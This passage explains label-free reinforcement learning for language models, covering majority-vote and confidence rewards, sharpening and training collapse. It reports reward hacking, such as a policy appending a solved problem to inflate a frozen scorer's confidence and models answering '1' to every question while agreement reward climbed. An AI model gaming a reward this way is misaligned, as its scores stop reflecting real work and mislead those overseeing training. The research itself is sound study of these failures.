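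The 92% figure makes the reward look better than it is. The model began at about 13% accuracy, so a reward of 0 for every response would have been right roughly 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Which responses get a positive advantage matters more. If two of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other six each give a different answer, only the two wrong ones become more likely.

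### Paying for confidence

Voting needs short answers to compare, but a program can compute confidence for any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, justify using confidence as a reward by pointing out that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks and that higher confidence often goes with correct answers.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step t it assigns a probability pₜ(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. Researchers turn these probabilities into a reward in several ways.

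*Negative token entropy* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, averaged over the T tokens of the response:

r = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

*Self-certainty* is the average divergence of the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability, from the model's distribution. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

r = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

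*Sequence probability* uses only the tokens the model actually wrote, yₜ:

r = log π(y | x) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

*No Free Lunch* (2025) lists self-certainty, token-level entropy and trajectory-level entropy as the main confidence rewards. Trajectory-level entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses, which equals the average of −log π(y | x) over sampled responses. It is therefore closely related to sequence probability.

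The first two formulas can disagree about which prediction is more confident. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a model that gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is

−(0.97 · log 0.97 + 3 · 0.01 · log 0.01) ≈ 0.17

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, so the entropy reward is −0.17. The self-certainty is

−¼ · (log 3.88 + 3 · log 0.04) ≈ 2.08

The table also includes a model that gives every token the same probability and one that splits nearly all its probability equally between two tokens.

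| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The evenly split model is much less confident than the one with a 97% favourite when measured by entropy, but more confident when measured by self-certainty. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unlikely at any given step.

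Rewarding a response's total probability favors short responses, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a response of 100 tokens has a total probability of about 5% and one of 200 tokens about 0.2%. When Zhao and colleagues used log probability to reward Qwen2.5-3B, its responses quickly shrank and its accuracy fell sharply. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens removed the preference for short responses but led Qwen2.5-1.5B to write overly long ones, and training became unstable.

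They therefore chose self-certainty as the reward for their method, Intuitor, which is otherwise ordinary GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven responses per problem, and compared Intuitor with GRPO that rewarded matching the true answer and GRPO that rewarded matching the model's own most frequent answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

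| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty produced most of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did, and slightly less than voting did. It also improved the model's programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward covers the whole response rather than just the final answer, and so encourages the model to lay out its reasoning before it writes code.

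This advantage in programming depended on the training setup and the model, however. Without a KL penalty, LiveCodeBench accuracy ended at 8.1%, lower than before training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.0% with self-certainty as the reward and 20.0% with true answers. OLMo-2, a model from another family, reached 2.8% with either reward.

Intuitor also depends on which model computes the confidence. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model scored every response. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues did not see this exploit when the current policy scored its own responses. But even before training, Qwen2.5-7B had a similar tendency to finish one problem and start on an unrelated one, and the original training recipe made this worse. The researchers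 had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) presents RENT, a method that uses negative token entropy as the reward, so more confident predictions receive higher rewards. In the paper's experiments, confidence was most closely related to accuracy in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and hardly related to it in the early tokens. In the paper's comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.0% to 27.0%, compared with 17.2% for majority voting and 20.0% for Intuitor.

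Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite ranking in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model on the same test and measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Training with the entropy reward lowered accuracy from 12.2% to 10.0%, while majority voting raised it to 20.0%. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, training collapsed in 11 with entropy and in 3 with voting. The ranking of these rewards evidently depends on the training settings and on when training stops.

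### Repairing the vote

Most later methods keep the idea of agreement and change how they measure or use it.

A simple vote treats a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one alike. Prasad and colleagues' method, ScPO, gives the clearer majorities more influence. It builds pairs of responses and trains with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser. The winner is a response with the most common answer, and the loser is one with the least common answer. With k responses, each pair gets the weight

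w = (winner's votes − loser's votes) / k

For the eight responses above, the winner would be a response answering 12, the loser would be the one answering 9 or the one answering 7, and the weight would be (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375. If 15 is correct, training on this pair makes the model favour one wrong answer over another, but it does not directly penalise the responses answering 15.

ScPO also discards questions on which too few responses agree. On MATH, a 10% agreement threshold left 6,700 pairs, in which the winners were 18 percentage points more accurate than the losers. A 50% threshold left 1,800 pairs with a gap of 57 points and produced the best model. A 70% threshold widened the gap to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs, and the trained model was worse.

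After two rounds of ScPO, Llama-3 8B's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. Similar training with true answers reached 64.3% and 20.3%. The ScPO results still depended partly on ground truth, because the researchers used held-out problems with known answers to choose the threshold and the best checkpoint. They had no held-out answers for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On those puzzles, the instruction-tuned version of the model improved from 11.6% to 18.1%, overtaking the much larger Llama-3 70B at 17.2%. Its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2% on the easy puzzles, but only from 0.4% to 2.5% on the hard ones.

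To handle weak majorities, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the leading answer only if the consensus meets strict criteria. It also adds negative labels that steer the model away from unpromising answers.

Another weakness is that all the votes answer the same wording of the question, so a misleading phrase can affect every response. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Co-Reward* (2025), the first version of a method now known as Co-rewarding, the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. This tends to remove the reward for errors that depend on the wording, but not for misconceptions that survive paraphrasing. Zhang and colleagues report that Co-Reward beat training on true answers by up to 6.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, it beat the plain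 majority vote in only 2 of 30 settings. Those runs trained directly on the test questions, mostly from small benchmarks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main experiments trained on the 7,500 MATH problems.

Voting also doesn't account for how a response reached its answer. After each intermediate step in a response, CoVo computes how likely the model is to reach each candidate answer. A response scores well if its steps consistently favour its own final answer and seldom favour another. This can penalise a response that switches between answers and happens to end on the most common one, but it can't detect a confident argument from a false premise.

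Two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common, so for open-ended text, *semantic voting* uses similarity instead of exact matches. A separate network turns each response into an embedding, and a response scores higher the closer its embedding is, on average, to the others. The reward therefore favours the most typical response, which may not be the best one.

ConsistRM uses consistency to train the model that judges responses rather than the one that writes them. This judge is a *generative reward model*, which writes a critique of a response before giving its verdict. Training uses the model's own consistent verdicts as pseudo-labels and gives higher rewards to critiques that agree in meaning. The trained model can then score other models' responses, but any bias its verdicts consistently share can carry over into those scores.

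### Rescuing a correct minority

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tries to let two correct responses outvote four wrong ones, which none of the previous changes is designed to do. It replaces the count with a graph in which each response is a node and only responses with the same final answer are connected. The strength of a connection, or *affinity*, depends on how similar the reasoning in the two responses is and how confident the model was when it wrote them.

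Every response starts with the same weight. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each weight by the ratio of the response's support from its neighbours to the average support in the group. Responses with above-average support gain weight until one cluster holds nearly all of it, and that cluster's answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses more strongly connected to that cluster then receive higher rewards.

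A larger cluster has an advantage because its members have more neighbours. Suppose n responses give the correct answer with affinity c between them, and a larger group of m responses gives a wrong answer with affinity c′. Mehrish and Vascon proved that the correct cluster wins only if

c > c′ · (m − 1) / (n − 1)

With two 15s against four 12s, the ratio is 3/1, so the 15s need an affinity three times as strong. CoRE measures similarity from overlapping strings of characters, and under its settings the affinity before any adjustment for confidence lies between 0.55 and 1. Similar reasoning can therefore raise the affinity by a factor of at most 1.8, and confidence has to supply the rest. If the reasoning were equally similar within each group, the average log probability per token would have to be about 0.27 higher in the 15s than in the 12s.

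The experiments fit this analysis. Without confidence, the graph did no better on average than majority voting. With both the graph and confidence, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. In the three cases that Mehrish and Vascon examined, CoRE matched the final accuracy of majority voting in 54% to 70% fewer training steps.

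CoRE's average gain of 1.3 points over a simple count is modest. Its largest gain was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA-Diamond, but a simpler vote that weights each response by its confidence did better there, with 36.2% against CoRE's 28.7%. On the harder MATH problems, CoRE beat that weighted vote in 13 of 14 cases. The same inequality also means that a confident group of wrong responses can overturn a correct majority. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the method relies on correct responses being more confident than wrong ones.

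### When is the majority right?

An answer's share of the votes is often a good guide to whether it is correct. Prasad and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between vote share and accuracy on their test sets. But even with a correlation this high, nearly all responses to some questions could give the same wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a majority answer can be wrong. In *population-majority bias*, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples is incorrect. In *sampling variation*, the most common answer in a limited sample differs from the one that would be most common over unlimited samples.

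They analyse the case with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct, and m the number of responses, which is odd so that there are no ties. Let B be 1 if the long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the long-run one. The probability that the vote gives the wrong answer is then

B + (1 − 2B) · V

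If the long-run majority is right, this equals V, and the vote fails only through bad luck. If the long-run majority is wrong, it equals 1 − V, and the vote succeeds only through good luck. A standard inequality for averages of independent samples limits the role of luck:

V ≤ exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. It is the same for ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, because both are 0.1 from one half, but their effects on accuracy are opposite.

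| Responses | Vote correct, ρ = 0.6 | Vote correct, ρ = 0.4 | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 90% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

More samples make the pseudo-label more reliable at an accuracy of 0.6, but at 0.4 they make the correct answer less likely to win by chance, so the model is rewarded more consistently for being wrong. The bound is loose for small samples, but it shows that extra responses cannot correct a wrong long-run majority.

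A model's average accuracy doesn't determine how accurate the pseudo-labels are, because ρ varies from question to question. Suppose a set of two-choice questions is split in half, and the model has an 80% chance of answering each question in the first half correctly and a 40% chance for each in the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, but with enough samples the vote is right on all of the first half and wrong on all of the second, so only 50% of the pseudo-labels are correct.

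When many answers are possible, the correct one can win with much less than half of the votes. If it appears in 30% of responses and no wrong answer appears in more than 20%, it will win in a large enough sample. The result therefore depends largely on whether the errors are spread across many wrong answers or concentrated on one. Arithmetic slips usually produce different wrong answers, while a misremembered formula can produce the same one every time.

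Sampling variation is easier to deal with, because a split vote is visible. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when fewer responses agree, and it matched or beat the best of the rewards they compared in 24 of 30 settings. They do not try to remove population-majority bias, which they say cannot in general be identified without outside supervision. In one of their runs, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, the share of responses that agreed climbed towards 100% while the accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed near zero. This run would have looked like a success from the votes alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external check to the vote to catch such errors.

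## What does training on agreement or confidence do to a model?

Training on a majority-vote reward makes a model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. Researchers call this *sharpening*. For the majority vote, it follows from the optimal policy derived earlier, which multiplies each response's weight by exp(r/β).

### Sharpening, one update at a time

Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. These responses earn a reward of 1, so their weight grows by a factor of e^(1/β). All other responses earn 0 and keep their weight. After rescaling, the new probability of the majority answer is

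p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. A majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which grow to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.39 over three updates. Its probability therefore rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so these numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

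Suppose the majority is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.30, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other answers.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Chance that 8 rollouts include no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 75% |

At the start, the correct answer can still win some votes by luck, and each win pushes the model back towards it. By the third update, the correct answer is missing from three quarters of the groups and can hardly ever win. A developer who later obtains an answer key may then have trouble undoing the damage, because if no response in a group is correct, every response gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

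The odds compound only if each update uses the current policy as its reference, as He and colleagues assume. With a frozen reference model and β = 1, the optimum for this question would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. In practice, the KL penalty constrains training much less. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs. They also tried β = 0.005, which makes the formula's multiplier e²⁰⁰, and this delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

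Confidence rewards can have a similar effect. If the reward is the average log probability per token, the update multiplies the weight of a response of T tokens by π(y | x)^(1/(βT)). For two responses of equal length with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and with βT = 1, the update squares the probabilities to give weights of 0.36 and 0.16. Normalizing these weights raises the first response's probability from 60% to about 69%.

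### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

He et al. turned the argument for majority voting into a theorem. If the majority answer to a question never changes during training and every update raises its probability p, then p converges to 1, with 1 − p shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. The model therefore ends up giving only its initial majority answer.

As stated, these assumptions are too weak. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.50. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, which is that every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the full optimum. Near the end of training, the gap then shrinks per update by a factor of about

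1 − η · (1 − e^(−1/β))

The fraction of the gap left after each update equals e^(−1/β) only if η = 1, meaning that every update reaches the optimum. With β = 1, a full update leaves 37% of the gap, while an update that covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum leaves 94%. Real training takes partial steps, so the stated rate is a best case.

The researchers checked the other assumption, that the majority answer stays the same during training, by training on four MATH-500 problems one at a time with 1,024 rollouts each. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems, and its probability rose from between 6.6% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. But the researchers' ordinary runs use eight rollouts. An answer with a probability of 6.6% is missing from 58% of groups of eight, so some other answer would often have won the vote.

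The theorem also treats each question separately, but in a real network an update on one question changes the answers to others. This can correct a wrong majority, as in TTRL. It can also make the model converge on one answer that was the majority for almost none of the questions, a failure the theorem rules out.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward, a method they call Self-Rewarded Training, using 16 questions per update and 32 rollouts per question. They did separate runs on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 past AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They compared each run with one that used the true answers, and tested both on three competitions outside the training data.

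Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy. On MATH and the AIME problems, peak accuracy essentially matched that of labelled training. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while labelled training continued to improve. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed the same collapse on DAPO.

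The agreement reward jumped just as test accuracy collapsed, so the run appeared to be improving if judged by reward alone. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with some incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash, and the answer 1, although the correct answer is 8.

Giving the same answer to every question maximizes this reward. A response can earn at most 1, and every response earns 1 if all the model's responses to each question agree. This is true of a model that always answers correctly, one that gives a fixed wrong answer to each question, and one that answers "1" to every question. Only the KL penalty in the objective can favor one of these models over another.

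The optimum that training finds depends on which is easiest to learn. Always answering "1" maximizes agreement on all 17,398 problems, whereas solving them takes mathematics that the model may not have. Shafayat and colleagues expect the model to learn the constant answer when that is easier than solving the problems. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, so a rise in agreement from 50% to 100% would outweigh up to 500 nats of divergence per response. As the answers became uniform, the text before them became close to random, because the reward depends only on the final answer and does not penalize incoherent reasoning.

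A further experiment supports this explanation. The majority votes were taken only once, from the original model, and kept as fixed labels, so answering 1 to every question earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Training was much more stable, and its accuracy was comparable to that of Self-Rewarded Training.

A model trained on fixed labels can still be overtrained. In an extreme test, He and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 1,024 questions and updated the model 1,024 times on that single batch. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competitions fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues kept generating fresh responses as the model changed, which may explain why their results differed.

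### Rise, fall and three ways to fail

He et al. looked for settings that would avoid collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log probability, and the raw probability of the whole response. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty, and the number of updates per batch.

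When the reward came from majority voting, the model's accuracy at first matched or exceeded what training on true answers achieved, then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all settings for the five rewards. Even with the most stabilising choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Taking the vote over more rollouts made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates caused the model to collapse within 20 steps. The later updates in such a batch rely on votes the model produced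 before the earlier updates changed it.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data at its best settings.
- **Brevity.** Rewarding the raw probability of a response led to very short responses, as log probability did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.
- **Repetition.** Rewarding low token entropy or high average log probability led to repetitive text.

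Repetition raises these rewards because they are averages over tokens. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5, which gives a reward of −0.5. If the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens, which are easy to predict and have an entropy of only 0.02 each, the average falls to 0.26 and the reward rises to −0.26, even though the answer is the same.

The researchers also trained 25 separate copies of the model on one MATH-500 problem each for 100 epochs, using average log probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training didn't change whether the model's *greedy* answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token) was correct, and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward during training was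 usually correct, even though the greedy answer started out wrong.

These 25 runs are better evidence about sharpening than about whether training helps overall, because they don't measure how training on one problem affects answers to others. In a follow-up, training on one problem at a time corrected the greedy answer to two other problems, even though the highest-reward responses to the training problems were mostly wrong.

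### Why small datasets delay collapse

He and colleagues trained the same model on subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, making 600 updates on each subset with 32 problems per update. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

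With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, and the votes soon become unanimous. All rewards in a group are then equal, so learning stops. With 16,384 problems, the model sees each one about once, so it keeps meeting new questions with split votes, and each pushes it further towards agreement. Shafayat and colleagues give this explanation for their runs on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, where accuracy levelled off without collapsing and the model settled on one response to nearly every question.

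He and colleagues add that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. They suggest the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that stops receiving updates also stops drifting.

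This helps explain why methods that train directly on a small test set have worked, although some runs on small benchmarks still collapsed in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

Training on easier questions also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes. Choosing the questions by the share of votes for the majority answer, which needs no labels, worked about as well as choosing them by the model's true accuracy. The average reward soon settled at around 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from further agreement. The researchers note that longer training could still end in collapse.

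### Is self-certainty safer?

He et al. found self-certainty unusually robust. Its performance held up across different numbers of rollouts and of updates per batch, but it improved the model less than other rewards did.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report the opposite. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems with self-certainty as the reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, and accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero. Three variants of the Qwen run discarded a random 10%, 20% and 40% of the responses and ended at 0%, 3% and 15% accuracy, respectively. A fourth variant gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group and 0 to the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%.

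One problem was to add up all the divisors of 284 other than 284 itself, then do the same with the total. At its best checkpoint, the model solved it with a self-certainty of 93.7. At the end of training, it computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors, checked the incomplete list repeatedly, and got the wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

The two papers used different setups. Lu and colleagues used three times the peak learning rate, started from Qwen3-1.7B rather than its base version, and trained on MATH rather than DAPO. The severity of the decline also varies within their paper. In another comparison, accuracy under self-certainty fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. In *No Free Lunch*, which also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with this reward, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.7% to 62.1% after 20 steps and fell to 53.2% after 80. Self-certainty can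 evidently be stable in one setup and fail completely in another, and nobody has isolated the cause of these differences.

Self-certainty also differs from the other rewards in theory. He et al. argue that the others all give a higher reward to a response that is more probable under the model. Self-certainty lacks this property because it depends on the whole distribution over next tokens, not on the probability of the tokens the model wrote. They acknowledge that their general argument for sharpening does not cover self-certainty.

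Lu and colleagues constructed an example in which the response with the highest self-certainty is wrong. Each response has two tokens. The first is the answer, B, C or W, and only C is correct. The second does not affect correctness, but the model predicts it with no confidence after B, some after C and the most after W, which adds 0, 1 and 2 to the self-certainty of the three answers. During training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting value times e^(dθ), where d is the amount added and θ grows as training proceeds.

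| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 4% | 95% |

Accuracy rises from 19% to 52% and then falls towards zero, while average self-certainty increases throughout the decline. The model ends up favouring the answer to which it initially gave the lowest probability, so this is not sharpening in the usual sense. Lu and colleagues describe the example as a strong simplification of a real language model. It proves that accuracy can rise and then collapse under this reward, but not that this is what happened in their experiments.

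SIF is a method based on the suspicion that average confidence hides too much, since a few very confident stretches can make up for doubtful ones. It ranks each response's tokens by confidence, divides them into ten bands, and compares responses band by band. One response beats another if it is more confident in at least eight bands, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. SIF also ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens. In the comparison where plain self-certainty fell from 69.7% to 62.7%, SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. That run lasted only 115 steps, which is too short to show whether SIF prevents the decline or postpones it.

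### Models that already follow instructions

The starting model matters as much as the reward. *No Free Lunch* trained several models on MATH with confidence rewards. The table gives its accuracy figures for self-certainty.

| Model and test | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 64.9% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
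| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 86.0% | 82.1% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 26.5% | 74.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |

The base version of Qwen2.5-3B improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned version declined from the start on both tests.

A breakdown of the base model's MATH-500 responses suggests why. Before training, it gave 291 correct answers, but 31 were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps, it gave 289 correct answers, with only one in the wrong format. The number that earned credit rose from 260 to 288, although the model was solving no more problems. After 40 steps, it gave only 261 correct answers. (*No Free Lunch* puts this total at 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, which matches the accuracy in the table.)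 An instruction-tuned model has fewer formatting errors to correct, so it has less to gain before the decline begins.

The paper's explanation is that confidence training first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence. In one example, before this training, Qwen3-1.7B correctly found that the remainder of a polynomial division was −13x + 3, but kept expressing doubt about it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps with the token-entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it made an arithmetic error and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Over 80 steps of self-certainty training, words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the words in the model's responses.

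The paper predicts that a model will benefit if it starts with high entropy. It tests this by averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. A blend with 15% of the instruction-tuned model had an entropy of 0.49 and improved clearly, while one with 20% had an entropy of 0.44 and barely improved. But the blends also differed in how well they followed instructions, so the test cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of formatting.

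The results of He et al. are evidence against entropy as the explanation. They compared two base models with versions that had undergone further supervised training. The base models had higher entropy but failed sooner. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, whereas its fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while the accuracy of a version trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs stayed above 80%. Further training before this stage may therefore reduce what a model can gain from confidence rewards and delay its collapse.

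### When sharpening is useful

Sharpening can be very useful when a model's most common answers are mostly right. Suppose a model is asked ten questions. On seven, the correct answer is the most common one and appears in 40% of responses. On the other three, it appears in 20% of responses and a wrong answer is more common. A single response is then correct 34% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, so it gets the seven right and the three wrong, and its accuracy rises to 70%. A single response is now as accurate as a majority vote over many responses from the original model, although the model has learned no new mathematics.

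The gain over an actual vote should then be much smaller, and Shafayat and colleagues found that it was. They trained a model directly on the test questions and compared its majority vote over 32 responses before and after training. The vote became more accurate, but the improvement was limited. Anyone who can sample 32 responses to each question and take a vote already gets most of the benefit without training.

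Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already trained on large amounts of mathematics, is the clearest success in *No Free Lunch*. When it was trained on self-certainty, its accuracy was still rising at step 80 on both tests. The paper attributes this to strong prior knowledge, which lets the model reason well with less hesitation. Part of the jump on GSM8K, from 26.5% to 74.2% in 20 steps, probably came from better formatting, since a model with this much mathematical training should already have been able to solve more of these grade-school problems.

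A model can also sharpen without losing correct answers. When Lu and colleagues used SIF to train the same model directly on the MATH-500 questions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight responses rose from 85.2% to 88.6% over 80 steps, with a peak of 89.6% at step 30. The accuracy of single responses rose more, from 50.0% to 69.3%. Most of that second gain therefore came from questions that the model could already answer correctly at least once in eight attempts.

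## Do improved scores show that the reward was informative?

A higher score is weak evidence that the reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because sharpening can raise a model's score without teaching it anything new. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on an uninformative reward, which gave each response 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. They compared this with four other rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

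| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting raised the score by 27.1 points, but rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4, so the gain from voting is not, by itself, strong evidence that the votes were informative.

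Other models responded differently. OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with rewards based on true answers, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than its training data. Rewards not based on true answers changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

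GRPO moves the weights in the direction Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) for each response. If the rewards are independent of the responses, so are the advantages, and the average update is

E[Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)] = E[Aᵢ] · E[∇ log π(yᵢ | x)] = 0

The expected advantage of each response, E[Aᵢ], is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero and the coin toss gives every response the same chance of reward. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are correct. In a group of eight with six correct responses, the coin toss on average rewards three of the correct ones and penalises the other three.

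Even if the updates average zero, each one can still move the model, so it drifts at random and one run may improve by luck. But Shao and colleagues saw gains of 15 to 20 points when they changed the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. Only a probability of 0, which makes all rewards equal, left the model unchanged.

### Amplifying an existing habit

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from *clipping*, a part of GRPO that the formula above leaves out. GRPO often makes several updates on the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how much they can change the model. Once the probability of a token in a rewarded response has grown by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, clipping stops the reward from raising it further.

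This limit favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 before it reaches the limit, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. A token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Random rewards combined with clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

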